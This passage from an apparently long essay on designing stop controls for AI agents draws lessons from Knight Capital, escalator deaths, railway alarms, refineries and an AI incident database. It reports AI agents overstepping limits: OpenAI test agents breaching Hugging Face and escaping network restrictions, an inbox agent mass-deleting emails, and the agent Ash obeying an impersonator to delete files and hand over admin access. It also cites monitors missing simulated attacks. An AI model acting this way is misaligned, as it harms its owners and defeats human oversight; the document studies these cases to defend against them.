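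Knight's staff could have disconnected the router itself, SMARS. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to halt SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Nothing in the SEC's order suggests that disconnecting was technically difficult. Deciding whether to do it seems to have taken longer than anything else. Disconnecting would have interrupted customers' business, and without a rule, staff had to weigh that disruption while they were still trying to understand the problem.

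The decision to halt a system should not depend on diagnosing the fault, because justifying a halt takes much less evidence than explaining it. At Knight, an account growing by billions of dollars for no known reason was enough to justify a halt. Staff could have stopped trading and looked for the missing code afterwards, without losing more money every minute.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The trading loss was much larger, and it had already given the firm as strong a financial reason to stop quickly as any company is likely to have.

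### From eight days to 30 minutes at OpenAI

A sign of trouble counts as noticed only when it reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI was even slower in the summer of 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. An internal team had seen an agent using the unauthorised message board in late May, but the people who led the security response in July didn't know the board existed or why it mattered.

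A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the activity to agents using the board to move through the network, and that on-call staff judged the evaluation didn't need to stop. So people noticed the problem and could have stopped the evaluation but chose not to.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI's next decisive alert came on 19 July, and the company began stopping evaluation runs that day. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. The first halts therefore came eight days after the intrusion began and 22 days after the June alert, but within hours of the alert that people acted on.

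OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a conference talk by OpenAI that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which uses AI to read the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This test favours the monitoring, since the company already knew what to look for. Even so, a day would have been ample time to halt the run if the responders had been willing to do so.

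OpenAI's new rule addresses that willingness by requiring responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false alarm. In June, staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation, whereas the rule makes pausing the default. Knight had no such rule, so its staff kept investigating without a deadline for giving up.

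A 30-minute limit suits a slow intrusion better than a fast fault. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $300 million in that time, and an agent deleting two emails a second would delete 3,600. The 30 minutes also start only when someone is paged, so they don't limit how long detection takes. Another company should copy the default but work out the number from its own budget.

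A written time limit doesn't guarantee that a run will be stopped in time. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, monitoring detected this about 15 minutes later and a human reviewer began work three minutes after that, but the run went on until about two and a half hours had passed. OpenAI then revised its procedures again. Perhaps nobody had graded the alert as severe enough for the 30-minute rule, since the company also found that when an agent failed to get the information it was seeking, staff sometimes took this as a sign that it had never got past the restrictions. Detection and the first human response together took about 18 minutes, and the rest of the delay came after the reviewer had started work.

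OpenAI has since shortened the last step. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service called Control Room that stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the September reviewer had used it immediately, the run would have ended about 19 minutes after the agent got out. OpenAI intends to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but faster detection and a firmer rule for deciding to intervene would shorten the total far more.

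### Automatic stops

If the five periods still add up to more than the available time after the designer has shortened them as much as possible, an automatic stop, such as one triggered by a light curtain, can remove the need for a person to notice the problem and decide to act. OpenAI has stated a goal of fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

The simplest automatic shutoff triggers when a measured quantity passes a set limit. Knight Capital's software already did this for one trading group, shutting down some of its strategies when they exceeded their profit and loss limits. The account that collected the faulty trades also had a limit, of $2 million, but it wasn't connected to the order router. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of nearly $2.5 million per second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in about a second, and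 a linked control could have stopped the orders while the loss was still trivial.

An inbox agent could likewise pause after 20 deletions until its owner approves more. At two deletions a second, it would pause after ten seconds, even if she were asleep. The drawback is that the same limit would also interrupt a legitimate clear-out of 3,000 emails. The limit also has to count emails rather than commands. Yue's agent issued commands that each covered everything before a given date, so a limit of 20 commands would have let it delete a whole inbox.

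Many harms can't be counted so easily. An AI monitor can look for suspicious behaviour instead, but it costs more and misses things. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's system adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* gives Anthropic's results from running 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each. The monitoring never caught half of the attacks and caught only eight every time. These attacks were designed to be difficult, so ordinary faults may be easier to spot, but a designer can't rely on such a monitor as they would on a light curtain.

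False alarms are the other drawback. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor checks 1,000 tasks a day, one of which is dangerous, and that it catches half the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about ten false alarms a day and one real alarm every two days, so only about one alarm in 21 would be real. If every alarm stopped the whole service for an hour, customers would lose it for about ten hours a day, and somebody would soon switch the monitor off. If each alarm paused only the flagged task while a person spent two minutes checking it, the checks would take about 20 minutes of staff time a day. Automatic stops should therefore halt as little as the danger allows and be easy to undo.

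Automatic stops can also fail to act. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, citing Fortune, says that in September an automatic mechanism failed to stop OpenAI's training run when it should have, and engineers had to stop it by hand. The manual control still needs its own time budget, calculated as if there were no automatic one.

### Permission that has to be renewed

Machines with *hold-to-run* controls move only while somebody keeps a button or pedal pressed. Letting go stops the machine, so nobody has to find a second control or decide to press it.

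Control Room applies the idea to software. According to The Insider, the program that runs a model requests permission from the service before producing output, and the service denies it once someone has stopped the task. The 35 seconds come from the program storing each permission for a while instead of requesting a new one every time. If the service breaks down or an attacker interferes with it, all requests to the models it covers are blocked until it recovers. This is suitable for research, where an interrupted experiment can usually wait, but not for a hospital ward.

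A person can instead keep the agent's permission active by confirming every ten minutes that they are still watching. If they fall ill or go home, the agent stops within ten minutes. But this removes much of the benefit of an agent that works unattended, and a bored user may write a script to do the confirming. This method makes sense for short, risky jobs, such as an agent's first hour on a live inbox.

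Requiring approval before each action is stricter still, and only this arrangement works when the budget is close to zero. Yue had asked for this, but her request was text in the model's context. If the program had required her approval before passing on any deletion, compaction couldn't have removed the requirement. But approving 3,000 emails at three seconds each would take two and a half hours. Approving them in batches of 100 would be quicker, but she would probably read each batch less carefully.

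### Slowing the harm or making it reversible

A rate limit on the agent's actions gives the person more time to stop it. The limit is the largest acceptable harm divided by the time the person needs. If the inbox owner needs 75 seconds and can accept losing 20 emails, the agent may delete at most one every 3.75 seconds. She can then walk the 40 metres and stop the agent before it deletes more than 20.

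A rate limit slows the agent even when nothing is wrong. At two a second, an agent clears 3,000 emails in 25 minutes. At the limited rate it takes a little over three hours, which hardly matters overnight but would be intolerable for an agent that trades shares or answers customers. A designer can reduce the delay by limiting only the harmful action, so that the agent reads and sorts at full speed but deletes slowly.

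Delaying an agent's actions or making them reversible allows more time to intervene before harm becomes unacceptable. If deleted emails stay in a bin for 30 days, the owner has 30 days to notice a wrong deletion instead of seconds, provided the agent has no permission to empty the bin. For an inbox, this is a better remedy than anything in the table, and many mail services already offer it. The drawbacks are extra storage and less privacy, because material the owner wanted gone stays for another month.

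The hold has to last longer than people actually take to check the list and respond. The retailer's 30-minute hold on refunds is too short if one employee checks the list only at the top of each hour, because a wrong refund issued at five past will go out before anyone looks. The retailer has to either check more often or hold refunds for more than an hour, which would make honest customers wait longer for their money.

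Some actions can't be undone. If the agent shows one customer another's address, the company can't make the first customer forget it. To prevent harms like that, the designer has to require approval before the action or deny the agent access to the addresses.

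## Checking that people recognise the control and will use it

Setting a time budget means assuming that the person at the halt control recognises it and is willing to use it. Neither is certain, even for the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press without training.

### The accidents at Davis station

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell near the bottom of a descending escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The machinery caught his coat, Braddish reports in *Escalator accident*. He tried to unzip it, but the fabric tightened around his neck, and moments later he lay motionless. More than a dozen people passed him in the next 22 minutes, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). An employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days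 later.

The stop button carried the legally required markings, but nobody who passed pressed it. Perez notes that two passers-by pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on, and that the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. The two had apparently seen that he was in trouble and were willing to touch a stranger, but they tried to free him and left the machine running. Summer Yue similarly spent several minutes messaging her OpenClaw agent before she ended its programs.

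After McCluskey's death, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, began a campaign reminding riders that they could stop an escalator by pressing the button. Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reports that the same escalator caught a woman's clothing on 31 July, and this time a fellow rider pressed the stop button. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The woman injured her hand.

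In the February accident, more than a dozen people had the chance to press a marked button, and none of them did. A designer therefore can't treat a clear label as proof that people will use a control.

The two accidents together are much weaker evidence about whether the campaign worked. If somebody pressed the button promptly in half of such accidents with no campaign at all, a failure followed by a success would still happen a quarter of the time by chance. The circumstances also differed. According to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), the rider who pressed the button in July was just ahead of the woman on the escalator, whereas Perez reports that people in February were walking past on a parallel staircase. The rider may also have known about the button for years, or may have learned about it from coverage of the video of McCluskey's death, which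 had been in the news for weeks by July.

People were already pressing these buttons before the campaign. In 2021, an escalator at Boston's Back Bay station threw riders on top of one another, and one of them found the red button and pressed it, CBS News reported. In Washington in 2018, a man in a wheelchair fell backward down an escalator, which dragged him until another customer pressed the stop button, according to *Adoption of WMATA Final Report E18438* (2019), from WMSC, the city's metro safety commission. Perez also cites a study of security-camera footage by Richard Philpot and colleagues, which found that at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts. The study covered fights and arguments, so it is weak evidence about machinery, but it does count against the idea that strangers normally do nothing.

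The accidents at Back Bay and in Washington were violent and unmistakable, but McCluskey stopped moving within moments, and some of the people who passed may have thought he was asleep or drunk. This difference may matter for AI systems, because an agent that is doing harm usually looks much the same as one that is working well, with text scrolling past and tasks turning green. People can't be expected to infer an emergency from that, so the display has to show that something is wrong and where the stop is.

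To find out whether its campaign works, the MBTA would need to record whether anyone pressed the stop in each escalator accident and how long it took. It could reasonably run the campaign in the meantime, because reminders are inexpensive. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) goes further and advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach an escalator. The equivalent for an AI agent is to have each new user press the stop once during setup, on the phone or computer they will use.

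### Washington's unpublicised buttons

Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalator stop buttons because pranksters might press them and cause riders to fall, according to a 1989 *Washington Post* report that Perez cites. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

The officials' fear was reasonable, since an abrupt stop can injure people. But hiding a control hinders rescuers more than pranksters. Pranksters have time to find an unmarked button and tell their friends where it is. Someone trying to free a stranger's scarf has perhaps a minute and has probably never looked for the button before.

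If a software company moves a stop command into a settings menu because customers kept pressing it by accident, customers who like exploring menus will still find it. Those who have never needed it won't know where it is when the agent starts emailing the wrong clients.

Even people who know the control take time to use it. WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) describes a rider who lost their balance and fell while taking a cart up an escalator in Washington. The station manager stopped the escalator about 57 seconds later. Since a trained employee took nearly a minute, a designer should hesitate before assuming that an untrained user will react in ten seconds.

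### When the control does something unexpected

A person can find the right control, use it correctly and still misunderstand what it does. In 1933, for example, the passenger alarm handle on British trains had a notice with instructions to pull it to stop the train. On current carriages, pulling the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who may keep going until the train reaches a platform where people can get out safely.

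The alarm lets the train keep moving because a train on fire is usually safer at a platform than in a tunnel. But a passenger who expects the alarm to apply the brake will probably think it is broken when the train doesn't stop.

In 2013 an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm but couldn't open the doors. About thirteen of them, including some children, climbed from the ends of the carriages onto the track. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that fear had spread because the passengers "perceived little or no response" and could see no staff. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that it had been received.

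Ten years later, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers evacuated themselves from a train at Clapham Common that was partly in a tunnel. The investigators considered the failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park a possible underlying factor. In both cases, people who got no response from the official control did something more dangerous. A user whose stop button doesn't seem to work may likewise unplug a computer while it is writing to a database.

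Buttons whose effect depends on how long someone holds them cause similar trouble. On many laptops, a short press of the power button puts the machine to sleep, and only a press of several seconds forces it off. In a panic, someone who doesn't know this may jab the button repeatedly, which won't force it off. A halt control should therefore respond the same way to a tap, a long press and a burst of taps.

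Many apps have a worse version of this fault, because the stop button turns into a "resume" button in the same place. A frightened user who presses twice stops the agent and immediately restarts it. Putting "resume" elsewhere on the screen fixes this and follows ISO's principle that restarting a machine should take more deliberate effort than stopping it.

### Trained supervisors who carry on

Training ensures that people recognise the control, but trained people also fail to stop when they should. A landing approach is *unstable* when an aircraft nears the runway too high, too fast or badly lined up. Pilots are then supposed to perform a *go-around*, abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again. They know how to do this and have the authority to do it, but only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to 2017 work by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis for the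 Flight Safety Foundation, cited by Perez.

This is probably the most discouraging number for anyone who plans to rely on a written rule for halting an AI system. Crews probably carry on because most of the other 97% of approaches end in an ordinary landing. They learn from each one that carrying on works, while a go-around uses fuel and time and may require an explanation. A supervisor who has let a slightly odd agent keep running twenty times without harm has likewise learned that carrying on works.

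Aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find difficult to ignore. A company can similarly have a separate program announce that refunds have passed the agreed limit and that the supervisor should halt the agent now. This is much harder to ignore than a rising line on a chart. The company should also count how often the conditions for a halt arose and in what share of those cases somebody halted the system. If it counts only the halts, a year with two halts looks quiet even if staff should have halted the agent sixty times.

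People who supervise automated systems also tend to trust the system's output over other evidence, which is called *automation bias*. An agent that reports "all refunds checked" gives its supervisor a reason to dismiss a customer who phones to say otherwise. It helps if the supervisor's screen shows the bank's records of payments received, because the agent doesn't write those records.

*Vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, is just as unreliable. Suppose an agent handles 500 conversations a day and makes a serious mistake about once every two months. Its supervisor would have to read about 30,000 conversations to catch one, and nobody will read the last as attentively as the first. A safety case that depends on a human monitoring the agent at all times therefore depends on something people do badly. It is better to send the supervisor a few specific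 cases and ask for a decision on each.

People explain away alerts that look familiar. At 2:51 a.m. on 15 November 2014, liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, set off high-pressure alarms at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. Unlike Knight Capital's warning emails, these were real alarms, and the control room received them. But staff attributed them to an old and common problem with condensate, which they believed to be mostly water, collecting in the vent pipes. The methyl mercaptan release killed four workers.

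The condensate problem made the dangerous alarm easy to misread, so repairing a minor fault that keeps setting off an alarm is safety work, even if the fault is harmless. If the fault can't be repaired soon, the alert should at least include a check that separates the usual cause from the serious one. For example, if an agent often trips its spending alarm on large but legitimate orders, the alert could show how many different customers are being paid, provided that number differs between a bulk order and a fraud.

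### The cost of needless stops

If everyone can find and use a control, people will sometimes use it to stop a system for no good reason. KETR's *Man On Train Misses His Stop, So He Pulls Emergency Release* (2015) describes a man on a Washington metro train who realised he had missed his stop, pulled the emergency release, pried the doors open and ran off with his child. This and an earlier malfunction made the commute miserable for other riders.

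People also deliberately misuse passenger alarms on British railways. Greater Anglia, a train company, recorded 219 malicious uses in 2018, or about three every five days across its network. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of nearly 19 minutes each. These delays are annoying, but they hardly justify removing the alarms.

The traditional remedy for misuse is a penalty. The 1933 alarm handle carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use, and London's railway byelaws still make it an offence to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", wording that protects a passenger who was honestly mistaken. But a threat printed on the handle can deter an honest passenger who is unsure whether to pull it, and it does little to stop a prankster who has already decided to take the risk.

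Penalties also depend on identifying the culprit. As Perez points out, when everyone present can press an escalator's stop, it may be impossible to find out afterwards who did. But software can record which account or device sent a halt command, so a company can leave threats of punishment off the button and deal with malicious halts afterwards. It should also tell staff that nobody will be disciplined for an honest mistake, because an employee who expects to have to justify a halt to a manager will wait for more evidence.

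Making needless stops less harmful is usually more effective than deterring them. Washington's glide stop does this for escalators, and a controlled stop can do it for many AI agents. On British trains, the driver limits the harm by choosing where to stop. This works tolerably with a driver on board, but an AI agent may have nobody in that role, and a control that waits for someone else's decision does not itself stop the agent.

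Easy restarting makes the largest difference. The retailer in the earlier specification would lose £2,000 a day while running on its fallback. If an authorised employee can restart the agent ten minutes after an accidental halt, the halt costs about £14. If the retailer has to wait twelve hours for an engineer, it costs £1,000. A real fault would cause £500,000 of damage, so preventing one would cover the cost of 36,000 needless ten-minute halts, but only 500 twelve-hour ones.

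| Time until restart | Cost of one needless halt | Needless halts that equal one £500,000 fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | £14 | 36,000 |
| 1 hour | £83 | 6,000 |
| 12 hours | £1,000 | 500 |

These figures assume that losses build up evenly and that customers don't leave for good, which stops being true if the agent goes down every afternoon. They are also not a reason to make the restart automatic, because ISO still requires finding out why someone pressed the button. After an accidental press, this may take only a minute. The employee asks the person who pressed it, checks the recent activity and restarts the agent.

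### Checks for software

The first things to check are the control's label and position. "Stop" is a better label than "End session", because ending a session may only close a window while the agent keeps running. Red is a less reliable cue on a screen than on a machine, because it can also mean recording, deleting or an error, so people have to recognise the control mainly by its label. The button should be in the same position on the phone and the computer, and stay visible while the agent is running.

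Reviewers should also look at what people try before they find the stop button. Many will close the window or swipe the app away. The designer has to decide whether that stops the agent. Either choice is defensible, since an agent meant to run overnight shouldn't stop when someone shuts a laptop. If the agent keeps running, the device should immediately show a notice that says so and includes a stop button.

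One action should be enough to halt the agent, even if someone performs it clumsily. If typed commands can halt the agent, the program that recognises them has to accept "STOP!!" and "stop, don't do anything" as well as "stop". This will cause some needless halts, for example when a user types "don't stop until you've finished". If restarting is quick, these halts do little harm, and accepting them is much better than having a control that works only for people who know the exact phrase.

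The app should confirm a stop in two stages. It should acknowledge the press within about a second, because the passengers at Holland Park first needed to know that someone had received their alarm. It should then report separately when the agent has halted, since a button that changes colour when pressed does not show that the agent has halted. This report must come from the program that carried out the halt, because a language model can write "I have stopped" while its instructions are still running. The report should also state what remains, such as two emails still waiting to go out.

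The absence of a signal also needs a fixed meaning. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book covered small explosive charges that crews placed on the rails to warn an approaching train. A driver who heard one had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of a further signal as a danger signal. By the same reasoning, an app that gets no reply to a halt command should treat the agent as still running.

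The remaining check is for controls that currently can't stop anything. A phone without a connection should remove its stop button, in keeping with ISO's rule on unplugged pendants. Greying the button out is weaker, because people press grey buttons anyway and may mistake the lack of response for slowness. Old browser tabs need particular attention because a user with three tabs open may press "Stop" in the one for yesterday's finished task, see "Stopped", and walk away while an agent is still working in another.

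## Deciding who may stop the system

A sales assistant sees her company's AI agent emailing the wrong customers and finds the stop button at once, but it requires an administrator's password that she doesn't have. Her supervisor may have the password and still not use it, because company policy leaves the decision to a director, or because the last person who interrupted a campaign had to spend a week justifying it.

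Perez cites the term "liability sponge," which M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang coined for a supervisor who takes the blame when an automated system fails but had no real control over it. A company creates one whenever it makes an employee responsible for stopping an agent but doesn't provide a working account, a view of what the agent is doing, and a manager who will defend an honest mistake.

### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

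The law lets anyone present press an escalator's stop button and punishes misuse afterwards, because a layperson can see the hazard and stopping is usually safe.

At a chemical plant, the wrong person pressing stop could cause an explosion, so US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", who work from written procedures. Other employees may refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, a right the Supreme Court recognised in *Whirlpool v. Marshall*. Refusing protects the employee but doesn't shut down the plant. Even a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, only recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court.

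Railways divide the power to stop a train because a stopped train affects those behind it. A passenger may raise the alarm, the driver decides where to halt, and controllers hold back other trains. When Parliament first dealt with passenger alarms in 1868, it required only a means of communicating with the crew. Current British rules require a way to reach "a person who is in a position to take appropriate action". That is a good test for any control that passes on a request instead of stopping the system itself. A "report a problem" link fails this test if the message waits for days in a support queue.

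Railway companies gave the power to stop an approaching train more widely, to whoever was likely to be near an obstruction, whatever their rank. According to Perez, the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required engine-drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen to carry explosive warning charges on duty. Any of them could lay one on the track, so a gatekeeper could stop an express without asking anyone. Later, crews could clip a wire across both rails, which made the signalling system register that stretch of line as occupied and turned the signals behind it to danger.

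### The refinery rule

In August 2012 a pipe failed at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The resulting fire endangered 19 workers, and some 15,000 residents sought medical attention (Wilson, 2017, *California's Revised Safety Regulations for Oil Refineries*). California then wrote a separate safety rule for refineries. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace-safety agency, says the new rule removed weaknesses that investigators had found in the older one.

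The new rule took effect in October 2017. As Perez describes it, employers must guarantee any employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown "based on a process safety hazard", and guarantee the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. An employee who notices a leak can report it directly to the operator, who can order a shutdown without permission from a manager with a production target. A later bill, SB 966, uses almost the same words and explicitly includes contractors' employees, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

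Letting staff recommend a halt to an operator is a good model for AI agents that are risky to stop. A sales assistant may not know what halting the agent would interrupt, but she knows that its emails are wrong. The model is weak where the operator can ignore a recommendation. A company could therefore send each one to the operator on duty, who must halt the agent or record a reason for not halting it within, say, five minutes. If the operator does neither, a separate program halts the agent. That default would be reckless in a refinery, but it is reasonable for an agent that writes emails.

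### The child and the oven

In Perez's scenario, an agent lets an oven overheat while a child is home alone. The child is the only one who can smell the smoke but has no account. Several others have some control over the system. A parent can open the app if they see an alert and have a signal. The oven's manufacturer may be able to switch it off remotely but doesn't know that anything is burning. The agent's developer can cut off the model, but that may leave the oven at its last setting.

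Giving the child an account wouldn't help much. A seven-year-old would have to remember a password in a room filling with smoke, and the same account might let her turn the oven on. Relying on the agent to notice the danger is no better. Perez cites tests of AI assistants in physical settings, published in 2025, in which the best model recognised an unsafe situation in only 13.4% of cases. Newer models may do much better, but the scenario assumes the agent has already failed.

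Perez would require the equipment's provider to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use to start a safe stop, without credentials or technical knowledge. On an oven, this could be a button that cuts power to the heating elements directly. Once pressed, the button has to stay in until an adult releases it, because the agent still has the task of cooking dinner and could otherwise turn the heat back on.

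If the child presses the button for no reason, the family loses a meal, so there is little to gain from restricting who can press it. But the button protects only against what happens in that kitchen. If the same agent is also ordering £900 of groceries, the child can't stop the order with the button at the oven. Perez accepts that a manual control works only for hazards that someone on the spot can interrupt.

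### Driverless cars and patrolling robots

In 2022, a Cruise driverless taxi pulled away from a San Francisco police officer who had stopped it. Perez counts this as one of only two cases in his data of a system resisting interruption. The officer's problem was simpler than that label suggests. Police have the authority to stop a car, but this one had no driver to obey the order, so the officer needed a way to keep it in place.

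California has since revised its rules for driverless vehicles, adopting the new ones on 28 April 2026. The emergency-response provisions came into force on 1 July, according to the tracking site Digital Policy Alert, which also gives the adoption date. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists what manufacturers must provide for police, fire and ambulance crews, including access to a manual override system and a two-way link to the manufacturer with a 30-second response time. Every year, manufacturers must also update their plans for dealing with emergency crews. The legal blog Inside Global Tech reports that these plans must explain how to handle the vehicle and remove it from the road, and that manufacturers must support the crews' training.

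Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports that manufacturers must then direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes.

The override is the most valuable of these powers, because a firefighter can use it without waiting for the company. The 30 seconds cover only the company's response. If a driverless taxi is blocking a fire engine, explaining the problem and getting the car moved could easily take two or three minutes. The link still helps when a crew doesn't recognise the model of car or can't get the override to work.

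These powers belong to the emergency services. Passengers also need a way to stop the car, but a car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway may kill them, so the railway arrangement suits them better. A passenger's button should make the car pull over at the next safe place and confirm at once that it is doing so, without waiting for a remote employee to agree. A button on the outside of the car is harder to justify. It could save a pedestrian trapped underneath, but anyone who wanted to harass or rob a passenger could use it to hold the car still. California sensibly gives the override to trained crews, although bystanders must wait for a crew to arrive.

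A slow robot in a shopping centre is an easier case. In 2016 a security robot patrolling a Silicon Valley mall ran into a small child, leaving the child with a scrape and minor bruises, and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall withdrew its robots within days. A stop button on the robot's body wouldn't have prevented the collision, but any adult nearby could have used it to keep the robot still afterwards. Stopping a wheeled robot is safe and causes little disruption, so everyone should be able to do it. A two-legged robot may fall on somebody if it loses power, so its public button should make it crouch or sit before cutting the power.

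### What was missing in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of AI incidents gives some idea of how often people lack the authority, rather than the equipment, to stop a system. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, as it stood in May 2026. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the rest. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

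Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or 80%. Institutions stopped it in most of the other 241: companies and other private organisations did so in 76, government agencies in 58 and courts in 41, while platforms and cloud providers cut it off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, which is what most people imagine a kill switch to be, stopped it in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents where no stop occurred, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Perez classified the missing element as legal or institutional if the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or compel their use.

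| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Among agents and other highly autonomous systems, authority was the missing element in only 5 of 35 cases. COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, is a typical case of missing authority. Critics documented its errors and racial skew for years. Any court could have stopped consulting it, but no institution was responsible for reviewing it and withdrawing it from use.

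Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but two coders who each picked "no stop" at random 80% of the time would agree in about 65%. The finding that most incidents had no stop is still fairly secure, since 83% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically had none. However, the models can also agree on a wrong code. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five.

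The models' judgments of whether a stop had been feasible matched in only 60% of incidents. Much of the disagreement was about authority, specifically whether a stop counts as available when a company could have switched off its system but had no duty to. Judgments differed on this point in 273 of the 972 cases, so the division into 340 and 632 is approximate.

The finding that authority was usually the missing element is even weaker. Perez has no agreement rate for it, and his instructions told the models to classify deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as lacking legal authority. Claude cited that instruction in 331 of the 506 cases in which authority was missing. Without those cases, authority was missing in 175 of 301, or 58%, a much smaller majority. The contrast with physical harm remains, but it rests on 64 incidents. The gap was technical in 51 of them, and 18 of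 those 51 involved chatbots, where the harm came mostly through self-harm or medical advice.

The database also collects things that went wrong, and cases where somebody halts an agent before it does any damage seldom make the news, so 80% is not the chance that an AI system will be impossible to stop. The study is more useful as a guide to where to look first. With a robot or an agent, the designer should check that a working control exists before arguing about who may use it. With software that scores loan applicants, the control probably exists already, and the organisation needs to name someone who may suspend the software and tell that person they have this authority.

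### The agent that obeyed a stranger

Each additional person authorized to stop an agent is another person an impostor could imitate. Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested impersonation in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) with an agent called Ash, which took instructions on the messaging platform Discord. A tester who was not Ash's owner repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users, then changed their display name to the owner's and tried again.

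The trick failed in the channel where Ash had already flagged the requests as suspicious. The tester then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own warnings. Ash judged who was writing mainly from the display name and tone, and it complied with instructions to shut down, delete files and reassign administrator access.

This single demonstration shows why a name is a poor credential, but not how often agents can be fooled. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent user ID to the agent's instructions, since Discord users can copy a name but not an ID. That would help, but the language model would still compare the IDs, and someone might persuade it to skip the comparison. Perez argues that the checks on identity and authority should run independently of the agent. Conventional software can easily compare two ID numbers, and the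 tone of a message doesn't affect the result.

The three instructions also differ greatly in how much they can harm the owner. An unwanted shutdown only pauses the agent until the owner restarts it. Deleted files may be gone for good, and a stranger with administrator access can do anything the owner can. Ash treated all three as requests an owner may make. If the program had required a stronger credential for deleting files and changing administrators, the stranger could have used the same trick only to interrupt the agent briefly. Permission to stop an agent should therefore not include permission to do anything else.

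Perez wants stop commands authenticated, but he also wants a manual control that works without credentials. The two requirements are compatible because having to be physically present limits what an impostor can do. Someone misusing the button on an oven has to enter the kitchen and can stop only that oven. A remote command can be sent from anywhere in the world, thousands of times an hour, and may reach every oven the company has sold. Remote controls therefore need authentication, and the check should be stronger the more systems one command can stop.

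The power to disable a stop needs the strictest protection. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had built it to reprogram the safety controllers that would shut the plant down in an emergency, and it was discovered only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown. An attacker who disables the stop leaves the plant running unprotected without anyone knowing of the danger, which is worse than the outage they could cause by triggering it.

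Authentication takes time, which in an emergency leaves less time to stop the system. Staff can do most of it in advance by signing in at the start of a shift, so that the button works with one press. Where a needless stop would do little harm, the program can also halt the agent first and check afterwards whether the request was genuine.

### Dividing the duties between companies

The developer, the deployer and a cloud company may each hold only some of an agent's halt controls, so they often have to act together to stop it completely. If they have no agreement, that cooperation is voluntary, as it was when antivirus firms, internet domain registries and service providers worked to contain the Conficker worm, which spread from November 2008. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit."

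Perez proposes a plan, agreed before the system goes into use, that binds every party whose help a stop would require. The duties should follow what each party can see and control:

- The developer builds the halt control, keeps it independent of the model, and provides a contact who can cut off the model at any hour.
- The deployer decides which people may need the control, gives them working accounts, and arranges the fallback.
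- Whoever runs the system from day to day watches it, has authority to stop it without asking, and passes on warnings from everyone else.
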